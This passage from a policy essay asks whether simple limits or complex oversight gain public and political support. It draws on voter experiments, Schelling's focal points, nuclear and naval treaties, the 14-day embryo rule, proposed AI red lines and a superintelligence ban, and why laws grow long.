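| Support, second study (520 people) | 5.08 | 4.56 |
| Likelihood of voting, first study | 5.52 | 4.83 |
| Likelihood of voting, second study | 5.79 | 5.06 |
| Trust in energy agencies, first study | 3.93 | 4.32 |

Technical wording reduced support, although the average stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale. It also made people less likely to vote and more inclined to trust the agencies in charge. This complicates the case against layered oversight, because people who cannot follow a proposal may be content to leave it to officials.

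A third group in the second study read the plain text in small, grey italics. They found it harder to understand than people who read it in a normal font did, but their support was almost the same (5.03 against 5.08). Shockley and Fairdosi still detect a small indirect effect of difficulty on support. But the plain text may also have reassured people by comparing the fuel to something they drink, in which case the two versions differed in more than complexity.

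Both groups also judged the same policy, worded differently. None of the experiments described here asked people to choose between a simple rule and a more complex arrangement with the same protection and cost. It therefore remains unknown whether complexity itself would lose votes if supporters explained the arrangement well.

Evidence from referendums also suggests that complexity hurts new proposals. *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias* (Hessami and Resnjanskij, 2018) scored the complexity of Swiss proposals from the official booklets, compared the scores with voter surveys, and found that complex proposals did worse. *All or Nothing*, an experiment on ballot measures with several provisions, found a negativity bias (a tendency to give unwelcome features extra weight) that was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue. Campaigners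 know about such tendencies. Shockley and Fairdosi quote a Salt Lake City campaign that told confused voters, "When in Doubt, VOTE NO!"

But voting no keeps the existing law, which may already be complicated. These results help explain why complicated new proposals fail, but they don't show that a simple ban would pass instead.

A much larger experiment gives complexity a smaller role. Fesenfeld (2022), in *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, asked 9,115 people in Germany and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals. The proposals used four measures:

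- subsidies for low-emission products
- standards for producers
- taxes on meat or fossil fuels
- restrictions such as meat-free days in public cafeterias or days without fossil-fuel cars in city centres.

Everyone first compared single measures. A randomly chosen third then compared packages that covered all four measures, each set at a high level, a medium level or no change.

On its own, a large tax increase made Americans 27.2 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, compared with 18.2 points inside a package. For Germans, the figures were 15.0 and 8.9 points. The effect of popular measures shrank even more inside packages, so people gave relatively more attention to costly measures. But complexity did not fundamentally reverse what people liked and disliked.

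Adding measures to a proposal could increase support for it. In Germany, a high fuel tax won 59 per cent support when combined with strong subsidies for cleaner transport and strict standards for car makers, but 30 per cent without either. The larger package did better because people liked some of the added measures.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison of taxes with bans. Strong restrictions reduced the chance of choosing a package by about 5 to 7 percentage points in both countries, which was less than high taxes did. A tax is about as easy to state as a restriction, so simplicity is unlikely to explain the gap. Cost is a more plausible explanation. The sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother, who studied attitudes to 16 climate policies in four European countries, argues that support depends on what people think a policy will cost them overall, and that political trust influences that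 judgement. However, the restrictions in Fesenfeld's experiment were fairly mild, so people might react differently to a complete ban.

### Simplicity in general and exceptions in particular

People can want simple rules in general and still reject them in particular cases. In *I am a Taxpayer ... Get Me Out of Here?!?*, Blesse, Buhlmann and Doerrenberg (2023) surveyed 2,432 Germans and found that more than two-thirds strongly favoured a simpler tax system. They then described three pairs of taxpayers who were alike except that one paid for a relative's care, gave more to charity or lived further from work. Only 29.8 per cent of respondents said in all three cases that both should pay the same tax. Of those who had said they wanted to abolish every allowance and deduction, 70 per cent still made at least one exception.

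Their support for simplicity also weakened easily. Arguments against simplification reduced it, while arguments in favour had no effect, perhaps because people already knew them. Support fell during the survey even among people who saw no arguments, apparently because answering questions about particular taxpayers made them think about what simplification would remove.

Polls about AI may also fail to show whether people prefer simple rules. If most people tell a pollster that governments should ban AI systems more capable than humans, they may fear the technology, distrust the companies or expect to lose nothing from the ban. None of these reasons involves simplicity. Asking separately whether experts should test and monitor AI would not show which approach people prefer, because they can support both.

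A better poll would randomly assign people to read about a ban, a licensing scheme or the same scheme in plainer words, all with the same stated costs and protection. It would also ask about exceptions, such as whether a hospital could use a banned system to develop a treatment. Without such comparisons, high support for a ban shows that people want limits on AI, but not whether they prefer simple ones.

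### Why people resist simple rules

*Who Likes Simple Rules?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists a dozen puzzles about how people choose policies and procedures, most of which suggest that people dislike simple rules. In his examples, drivers object to speed cameras and prefer police officers who can let them off. Critics attack Britain's National Health Service for choosing treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted year of life gained. University departments tell new professors to publish "enough" papers but refuse to give a number. Most of the people involved could understand a fixed rule, so being easy to understand is not enough to make a rule popular.

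Hanson's best guess is that most people expect discretion to favour them because they consider themselves unusually clever, charming or well connected, and that asking for an impartial procedure would suggest they are not. In May 2019 Hanson polled Twitter users about police discretion over arrests. Of the respondents, 77 per cent expected it to favour them, and 59 per cent thought the police would use it to arrest the people who did more harm.

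The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that self-interest explains much of this. In *Response To*, he notes that people who thought the police would use discretion well also tended to expect to benefit. About 83 per cent of them did, but so did 68 per cent of the other respondents. The poll reached mainly Hanson's followers, and did not ask whether they wanted the police to have discretion.

Mowshowitz offers other explanations, some of which are reasonable objections to fixed rules. People learn to game any measure that a rule spells out, and officials who openly put a value on something attract blame for it. The less respectable explanations are that discretion can hide considerations the law forbids, give powerful people more influence and help insiders take money from everyone else. The writer Sarah Constantin suggested distrust as a further reason. People may like impartial rules in principle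 but expect the powerful to ignore them, so that a new rule would bind only people without power.

Hanson's explanation doesn't fit most voters' views on AI well. Drivers have to obey speed limits themselves, but very few people will ever train a frontier model, so most voters have little to gain from a lenient regulator. Developers have much more to gain. If Hanson is right, they should want discretion, while the public should be fairly comfortable with strict limits on companies. His explanation would apply to voters if a law restricted their own use of AI, for example at work or in school.

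The health service example is more relevant, because a regulator who published an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe would be openly weighing lives against other benefits. Fear of blame might lead officials to prefer a vague duty to keep risks "reasonable". It could equally lead them to a ban, which doesn't require naming an acceptable number of deaths.

Another of Hanson's puzzles is a problem for adaptive oversight. People who would accept either of two policies often object to a randomised trial comparing them. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who opposes either policy may oppose the trial. If 20 per cent object to each policy and the objections are independent, 36 per cent object to at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). By Mowshowitz's estimate, this accounts for about half of the extra opposition in the study behind the puzzle. The rest seems to be dislike of experimenting on people,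 which could make it harder for regulators to compare safeguards. Regulators can still learn from accident records, as in the chlorine example, without assigning anyone at random.

### Whether officials respond

Another puzzle casts doubt on the premise that officials respond to public support. In many European countries the government calculates people's tax bills, while Americans must prepare their own returns. Hanson says the loudest opponents of change expect to pay less under the present system. Mowshowitz instead blames tax-preparation companies such as H&R Block, which profit from that system, and has never heard of an ordinary person who likes it. If Mowshowitz is right, a small group with a lot to lose has blocked a simple reform that most people would welcome.

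The German survey raises a similar doubt. Blesse and colleagues note that most tax systems stay complex, and tend to become more so, despite wide support for simplification. Officials may be ignoring the public, or they may be responding to demands for particular exceptions from the same people who support simplification.

Fesenfeld reviews earlier research and describes public opinion as an important driver of policy and a constraint on costly measures, especially when an issue attracts a lot of attention. A proposed ban on a frightening use of AI might well attract that attention, but the details of an audit requirement probably would not, so officials would be freer to settle them with the companies.

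## Simple limits as points on which rivals can agree

Rivals who never consult the public may still agree on simple limits. Two governments bargaining over a weapon, or two camps divided by a moral question, usually have many possible compromises and no shared way of ranking them. They can settle on a limit that stands out from the rest.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why it is hard to settle on one of many acceptable terms. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would take as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would have conceded a little more, and the other knows it. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. His remedy was for one side to commit itself, for example by making an enforceable bet that it will pay no more than $16,000. That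 helps whoever commits first, but if both sides do it, they will deadlock.

### Focal points

Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes focal points, which are outcomes that people converge on because each expects the others to do so. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he offered a prize to pairs who named the same side of a coin, 36 of 42 people said heads.

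He then gave the players conflicting interests. If both said heads, one player got $3 and the other $2, and if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Most players still chose heads, both among those who would gain more from heads (16 of 22) and among those who would gain more from tails (15 of 22). Those 15 accepted the smaller prize because they expected the other player to say heads.

The conflict of interest weakened the effect. Two people picked at random from the original game would match about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in the game with unequal prizes and 50 per cent if everyone tossed a coin. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and the groups were small.

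A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. In one puzzle, people had to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. In another, two commanders had to divide territory without talking, and would fight if their lines did not match. Fourteen people on each side drew the line along a river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

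### Why "no gas" could hold

Schelling used this reasoning to explain why the main powers of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. They could have tried a partial limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Schelling thought some of these limits might have made sense and many would have been fairer to both sides. But "no gas" was almost the only limit that both sides could identify without discussing it.

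One of the three premises of Schelling's argument is that bargaining is difficult. Enemies at war can seldom exchange drafts, and if they misunderstand each other at the first attempt, they may lose the chance to set any limit. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes passages from his later book *Arms and Influence* that extend this point to open negotiations, where there can be too many possible compromises and too many ways for wording to favour one side.

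Rivals must also be able to recognise violations. Any gas shell breaks a limit of "no gas". If the limit were "gas only against soldiers", a side whose civilians had died would have to decide whether the enemy had aimed at them.

The argument also assumes that a small exception invites the next one. Schelling asked of nuclear weapons, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" A government that uses a nuclear weapon against an important bridge will soon find a second target almost as important. He also thought American restraint in the Korean War made later restraint easier, because each year without nuclear use strengthened the expectation that nobody would use nuclear weapons.

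The gas example is weak evidence that limits hold because they are simple. Japan used gas in China against troops who could not reply in kind. The line between gas and no gas was just as simple there, so simplicity cannot explain why the limit held in Europe and failed in China. Fear of retaliation explains the difference better. Schelling relied on reciprocity to enforce such limits, and gave simplicity the smaller role of letting each side know what the other will treat as a breach. Even what counts as gas has been disputed. The United States used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical warfare, did not cover it.

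### Nuclear tests

Arms control is a harder test of the three premises, because governments could talk and had years to do it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty, while they negotiated. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, called this pause a genuine instance of arms control, although it had no written terms and no inspectors. Each side probably expected the other to resume testing if it did.

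The pause in nuclear testing lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in October the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever built. The two governments had no smaller limit to fall back on. Schelling had warned that rivals who break one limit may not find another in time.

A permanent ban on all tests would have been the simplest treaty, but the governments could not agree on how to check compliance. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Schelling's essay describes how the problem had already grown between two conferences, when researchers devised "decoupling", a way of muffling an underground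 explosion. He expected negotiators to meet such surprises in every case.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Explosions in the open scatter radioactive debris that other countries can detect for themselves. Once the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain dropped underground tests from the agenda, they finished the text in about ten days.

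The 1963 treaty passed over the simplest limit, a ban on all nuclear tests, and exempted underground tests because nobody could check a ban on them. This was a large exception, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. But neither returned to testing in the atmosphere, which counts against the idea that any exception will spread. The surface of the ground is a conspicuous boundary, like the river on Schelling's map, and a ban with an exception that stops at such a boundary may be about as stable as a ban with no exception.

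The next limit, set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, was purely a matter of degree. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT, from 31 March 1976. No physical or geographical boundary separates 150 kilotons from 140 or 200. Although the limit was easy to understand, compliance was hard to check because outsiders had to estimate an explosion's size from the seismic waves it produced. Those waves travel more efficiently through the hard rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock beneath Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada could make a Soviet test look about three times its true size.

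During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the treaty, while many seismologists thought the estimated yields were consistent with compliance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, with a verification protocol many times longer than the original text.

Schelling's theory suggests that such an arbitrary number should have been fragile. Both sides carried out tests above the limit before its starting date in 1976. As far as anyone can tell, they roughly kept to it after that, although it did not become binding until 1990. Governments with time to talk can evidently keep to a limit that isn't set at a natural boundary, but they may still need a complicated arrangement to convince each other that they are keeping to it.

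Schelling's essay also contains an argument for complicated agreements. Any single measure is likely to favour one side, but in a larger package the biases tend to cancel out. Suppose one measure would gain the United States 5 points and lose the Soviet Union 1, while another would do the reverse. Each government would reject the measure that hurt it, but both would gain 4 points by accepting the pair. So although rivals can settle on a simple limit more easily, it may leave them without other measures to trade.

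### Ships built to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 consisted largely of numerical limits. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and similar vessels), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. If every ship were the maximum size, the United States and Britain could have 15 each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

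The American delegation opened the conference by proposing that everyone stop building and that relative strength stay roughly where it was. That proposal looks like a focal point, but the exact ratio came from ordinary bargaining. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American total. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's instructions and learned that Japan would settle for 60. Japan also obtained a promise that the United States and Britain would not fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

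Rivals can agree on a limit and still compete within it, as they did with cruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Few existing cruisers were that large. Within a few years all five navies were building ships right up to both limits, because a smaller ship would have been at a disadvantage against a rival's. The London treaty of 1930 then restricted cruisers with the larger guns and allowed more of those with guns up to 6.1 inches. Japan built four ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and later replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

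The 10,000-ton limit was also hard to check, since the treaty did not provide for inspections and foreign observers could not weigh a warship. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded it. British dockworkers got direct evidence only in 1936, when the damaged Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to stop at Gibraltar for repairs.

The treaty halted most battleship construction for over a decade, which saved a great deal of money. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The numerical limits were a workable point of agreement while the parties wanted one, but they redirected the rivalry towards whatever the treaty restricted loosely or not at all.

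### Fourteen days

The 14-day limit on embryo research settled a moral disagreement. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* explains that some people believe a human embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, while others see only a collection of cells. No fact about embryos would make these groups agree. In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock how to regulate in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and related research. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. An American government report had suggested the same limit in 1979, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

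Medical bodies had proposed several limits to the committee. CMDA, an American association of Christian doctors and dentists, notes from the committee's report that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists favoured 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. The British Medical Association favoured 14, and two other bodies preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has finished embedding itself in the womb. The biological argument for 14 days was that soon afterwards a furrow called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into identical twins.

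Warnock (2017) later explained why the limit was set in days. If the law had named a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have said that it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock wrote, and everyone can keep records. The limit could have been a slightly different number of days, but it had to be fixed.

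The law is a little less simple than the remark suggests. Parliament prohibited keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears and then, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes, added that the streak is treated as present by the end of day 14 at the latest. If the streak appears on day 13, research must stop then. Lawmakers thus gave an ambiguous biological term an outer limit that an inspector can check in a laboratory's records.

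BioEdge's *Warnock reminisces about her famous report on embryo experimentation* excerpts an interview in which Warnock said the definite number was the only reason the proposal got through Parliament. She was well placed to know, but she was also judging her own work. The six years it took to legislate also helped. Prospect's *Should the 14 day limit on embryo research be extended* reports Warnock's view that the delay gave researchers time to explain the benefits. The sociologist Sarah Franklin described the limit as a compromise between partly conflicting lines of reasoning, which meant people could accept 14 days for different reasons.

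The limit has now lasted 36 years in British law, and many other countries have adopted it. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a 2025 commentary, credits its clarity, stability and the public trust it has fostered. But for most of that time the limit did not restrict researchers in practice because, according to Warnock, nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days until 2016. The ethicist Anna Smajdor suggests, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), that the limit may have been only a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept.

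The limit was therefore first really tested in 2016, when two teams reached it and stopped. Researchers have kept to it since, but *The beginning of becoming a human* counts at least one article a year proposing to move it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own prohibition on work beyond 14 days. Scientists had easily accepted the limit before they could reach it, but began to contest it as soon as it restricted their work.

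Choosing a replacement for the 14-day limit has been difficult. In 2016, the law professor Henry Greely wrote that he saw no politically acceptable line after 14 days (quoted in Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*). But in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), he suggested four or five weeks, because researchers can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos from that period. Others have suggested 18 or 28 days. Each proposal has a rationale, but none stands out as 14 days did once it was law.

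Warnock thought that even two or three more days would be scientifically valuable, but she opposed any change for the time being. She feared that opponents of embryo research would treat a change as proof of a slippery slope, and wrote that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block one. Her reasoning relies on the same premise about exceptions as Schelling's, applied to domestic politics.

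British institutions are now testing it. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research, recommended letting researchers apply case by case to study embryos for up to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) adds that the law's reference to the primitive streak would also have to change. The government did not take this up. Minutes in the papers for the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) record the chair's disappointment that May's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, left out the regulator's reforms.

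The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent advisory body, recommends a new maximum of 30 days. Anyone working beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for the particular project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. This would keep a fixed outer limit and add discretion within it. Participants in the council's public dialogue had asked for both a clear limit in law and continued oversight.

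Opponents responded at once. LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), which carries a statement from the campaign group Right to Life UK, describes the plan as "extreme and inhumane". Any change needs an Act of Parliament, so the current limit stands for now. If Parliament changes the limit once and the new limit lasts for decades, Warnock's fear will look exaggerated.

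### Red lines for AI

Campaigners on AI have adopted the same method. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for. The organisers gave examples, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or allowing systems to copy themselves without human approval, but the call itself left governments to choose the lines.

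A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Early signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry.

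A coalition against superintelligence resembles the one behind the 14-day limit on embryo research, since people could join for very different reasons. It is weaker evidence that rivals can agree, because most signatories had nothing to give up. Warnock's committee also settled on a particular day, whereas people can sign a statement against superintelligence while disagreeing about which systems it covers, and so may still disagree widely about the limit.

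Governments do have something to give up, and so far they have said less. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

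"Human control" is as simple a limit as "no gas", but it is much less clear what would violate it. An officer who studies each target for an hour is involved in the decision, and so is one who approves a hundred of the software's suggestions in ten minutes. A foreign government would see the same missile in both cases, and also if no human had taken part.

### Easy to say and hard to check

The main objection to such prohibitions is that their central terms have no agreed test. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An inspector would need to know which tasks count, how large a margin is significant, and how to classify a model that beats every mathematician but cannot run a small shop. Results also depend on the tools and computing time a model gets during the test. And a ban on development has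 to apply before the system exists, so the inspector would have to predict what a training run will produce.

"Self-improvement" is no easier. Developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments that help build the next models. A ban on any such help would cover ordinary programming tools, while developers could easily avoid a ban on fully automatic research by having one person approve each step. The possibilities in between differ by degree, and Schelling expected limits to fail in such cases. He wrote that everybody knows the difference between a nuclear bomb and an equal weight of ordinary explosives, but there is no comparably clear sign that a model has become superintelligent.

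Supporters of a prohibition can reply that lawmakers often agree on a term first and make it precise later. "Primitive streak" was ambiguous too, until Parliament attached a number of days to it. Days are a good proxy for development because embryos develop on a fairly regular timetable. AI models have no such timetable, and training compute, the usual measurable substitute, is a less accurate proxy for what a model can do. Anyone who wants to write a pause into law, as a moratorium bill in California would, has to choose a proxy or leave the decision to officials.

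A more promising reply is to put the line well short of the danger, at an event people can observe. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research falls before any nervous system has formed, so nobody has to determine when an embryo begins to feel. An AI agreement could similarly bar developers from letting a model start a large training run without a named person's approval, and require a record of each approval. This rule would delay many harmless runs, and the approvals could become a formality. But an inspector with access to the company's records would at least know what to look for.

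Within one country, it is also reasonable to leave the term vague and let a regulator judge each case. The Australian nursing-home inspectors applied vague standards consistently once they and the homes shared an understanding of them. But rival governments would each suspect the other's regulator of leniency, and the reason for choosing a simple limit is to avoid that kind of argument.

Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that verification matters less if every government fears the result. A government that expects superintelligence to escape human control has no reason to build it secretly, whatever its rival does. But a government that expects a lasting advantage from building it first has a strong reason to cheat, however clear the ban. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It prohibits developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides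 for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for almost two decades, much of it in laboratories that officially did civilian research.

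## Why lawmakers choose simple rules, and why laws still grow complex

Legislatures can act by majority, whereas treaties need the consent of every party, and legislators also have to win the next election. Political scientists have described four motives that might lead them to choose simple rules, though each can also favour complicated law. Legislators may want to claim credit for a visible rule, monitor an agency with little effort if outsiders can spot violations, bind successors and agencies they distrust, or avoid blame for difficult judgements. Most of this research concerns the US Congress and was designed to explain other things, such as how Congress controls its agencies.

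### Credit for a visible rule

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew described how members of Congress seek re-election. They claim credit for benefits that voters will believe they personally delivered, such as a new bridge. They also take positions, which requires only a speech or a vote. A simple rule suits both purposes because it is easier to describe and to connect with a result. For example, a ban on storing more than 50 tonnes of chlorine at a factory is easier to explain to voters than a duty to write a risk plan for a regulator to review.

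Politicians seem to believe that complicated programmes earn less credit. *Kludgeocracy* (Teles, 2012) describes how Republicans under George W. Bush accepted a popular prescription-drug benefit for the elderly but insisted that private insurers run it. According to Teles, they hoped that old people would thank the insurers and that Democrats would struggle to take credit. Teles also cites Suzanne Mettler's finding that Americans who save for education through tax breaks do not experience them as a government programme.

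But in Mayhew's account, legislators gain most from providing benefits, such as exemptions, to a particular place or group. A senator can advertise a chlorine cap to the whole state and then claim credit with one local employer for exempting its warehouse.

### Alarms that outsiders can raise

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for Congress to check on agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members look for problems themselves by holding hearings, reading documents and commissioning studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, members give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, then wait for complaints. According to the summary in Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, legislators should prefer fire alarms because outside groups do the monitoring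 and members spend time only on problems their constituents care about.

Oversight that relies on outsiders to raise the alarm works better when they can recognise a violation. This favours simple rules, although the original argument did not advocate them. A neighbour who counts too many tanks at a factory can report a breach of the chlorine cap, but few neighbours could tell whether the factory's risk plan was any good.

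A limit on training compute, like the cap on fishing, would give outsiders little to report, because only the developer, and perhaps the company that rents it computers, can see how much a training run uses. For fire alarms to work, Congress would have to require records and protect employees who reported violations, which would make the law longer. People can raise an alarm under a vague standard, however. A nursing-home resident's daughter can complain about undignified treatment without consulting any regulation. Fire alarms suit frequent, visible harms best, since a rare catastrophe may give nobody a reason to complain until it happens.

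### Tying the hands of successors

An interest group that persuades Congress to create an agency knows that its opponents may one day run the agency. The political scientist Terry Moe argues that this fear shapes the agency's design from the start. In a passage quoted in de Figueiredo (2001), *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, Moe writes that winners choose "detailed formal restrictions on bureaucratic discretion" and complex procedures. They accept a less effective agency so that opponents cannot easily redirect it.

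Opponents with enough votes to demand a compromise add their own procedures to a law. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, business groups did not want a single agency to write workplace rules, enforce them and judge appeals. Congress therefore gave appeals to a separate commission.

Moe's argument gives legislators a reason to prefer rules to standards, because a hostile successor has less room to reinterpret a rule, but it gives no reason to keep the rules short. A 50-tonne cap would bind an unfriendly regulator, but so would 40 pages of rules on how to test the tanks, and the longer version might leave fewer gaps.

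Recent US Supreme Court rulings have given legislators who want an agency to act more reason to spell out its powers. As Maria Lucia Passador describes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and agencies may not decide questions of exceptional economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised them to.

De Figueiredo asked how the incentive varies with a party's chances of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party values its programme at 100 in each year it governs and at nothing in other years, because its opponents dismantle it. If the party fixes the programme in detailed law, the programme is worth only 70 a year, but it keeps that value whoever governs.

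- A party that expects to govern nine years in ten averages 90 without the detailed law, so it keeps the programme flexible.
- A party that expects to govern one year in ten averages 10, so it ties the programme down when it gets the chance.
- Two parties that each expect to govern half the time average 50, so both have reason to tie their programmes down. They might do better still by agreeing to leave each other's programmes alone.

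De Figueiredo finds a similar pattern with a more general model. When one side nearly always wins, only the weaker side insulates its programmes. As elections become less predictable, the two sides become more likely to both insulate or both cooperate. The most rigid laws should therefore come from groups that don't expect to hold power for long. Campaigners who win a vote on AI during a brief public alarm may be in that position.

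Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) explains why such laws last in the United States. A bill has to pass many veto points, where a committee, a chamber or the president can stop it, so defending an existing law takes a much weaker coalition than passing it did. In a parliamentary system, a new government can usually repeal what the last one enacted. Yet the 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted for decades in Britain, so veto points cannot be the only thing that protects a law.

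### Blame for judgement calls

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for losses than about claiming credit for gains, because voters react more strongly to losses. One way to avoid blame is to settle a painful decision in advance. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver gives the example of European laws that automatically cut pensions or raise the retirement age as people live longer. The politicians who passed them wanted to have "clean hands" when the changes took effect, long after the vote.

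Politicians can also override such mechanisms. Swedish and German governments softened automatic pension cuts before elections. In the United States, Barack Obama and congressional Republicans postponed automatic spending cuts due on 1 January 2013, although the cuts began two months later. To create such a mechanism, legislators must also agree on its trigger and consequences. Weaver points out that if the American pension system ran short of money, Republicans would probably want a trigger that raised the retirement age, while Democrats might prefer one that raised payroll taxes.

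Lawmakers can also avoid blame by passing the decision to somebody else. Congress has let independent commissions choose which military bases to close, and then accepted or rejected each list as a whole. It can also give an agency a popular goal, such as clean air, and let the agency decide who pays for it. The law professor David Schoenbrod has argued since 1993 that delegation gives Congress an incentive to make regulation more complex. Without that incentive, Schoenbrod (2020) contends, Congress could enact simpler rules that would work better. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each of the three major proposals on frontier AI before the US Congress would create a new regulator. Each would therefore hand that regulator some of the hardest decisions.

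Whether legislators set a simple rule or let a regulator decide probably depends on whom they expect the rule to hurt. If a chlorine cap would close a factory that employs thousands of voters, they have reason to leave the decision to a regulator. They have reason to vote for the cap if it would cost a few distant companies money, while a leak would lead voters to ask why nobody had set a limit.

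### Longer and longer rulebooks

If these motives reliably produced simple law, legislation should have stayed short. In financial regulation it has not. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech from the Bank of England, compared several landmark texts:

| Text | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 1988 | 30 |
| Basel II | 2004 | 347 |
| Basel III | 2010 | 616 |
| Glass-Steagall Act | 1933 | 37 |
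| Dodd-Frank Act | 2010 | 848 |

The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must have. Capital is money from a bank's owners that can absorb losses. The 616-page figure for Basel III includes Basel II and a set of changes made between the two, so the third accord added fewer than 616 new pages.

Under Basel I, a bank sorted its assets into five broad classes and could work out its capital requirement with pen and paper. An ordinary company loan of £100 required £8 of capital, and a mortgage of £100 required £4. The rules were easy to check, but a loan to a shaky company required the same £8 as a loan to a sound one, so banks could take more risk without raising more capital. From 1996 regulators let banks use their own statistical models for some risks, and Basel II rewarded banks that did so with lower requirements. Within a generation, the number of calculations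 a large bank needed rose from fewer than ten to several million. Haldane and Madouros found that, among the biggest banks, a much simpler ratio better predicted which would fail in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

The change seems even sharper between the two American laws, both responses to a financial crisis. Dodd-Frank was 23 times as long as Glass-Steagall and called for almost 400 further regulations. By July 2012 agencies had finished a third of these, and the finished rules filled 8,843 pages. Haldane and Madouros projected that the full set would fill 30,000 pages, about 800 times the length of Glass-Steagall.

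That comparison exaggerates the change. The projection includes the regulations that agencies wrote under Dodd-Frank, but the 37 pages exclude any written under Glass-Steagall. Congress also passed separate laws on securities in 1933 and 1934, whereas Dodd-Frank covered derivatives, mortgages, consumer protection and much else in a single act. Central bankers and supervisors, rather than elected legislators, wrote the Basel accords, so the growth of those accords is weak evidence about what wins votes.

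A longer law does not necessarily leave less discretion, as with the nursing-home code. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was more than 2,400 pages long. Magazinnik, drawing on work by the political scientist Rachel Potter, notes that it still did not settle whether insurers had to cover contraception without charge, and the health department decided that they did.

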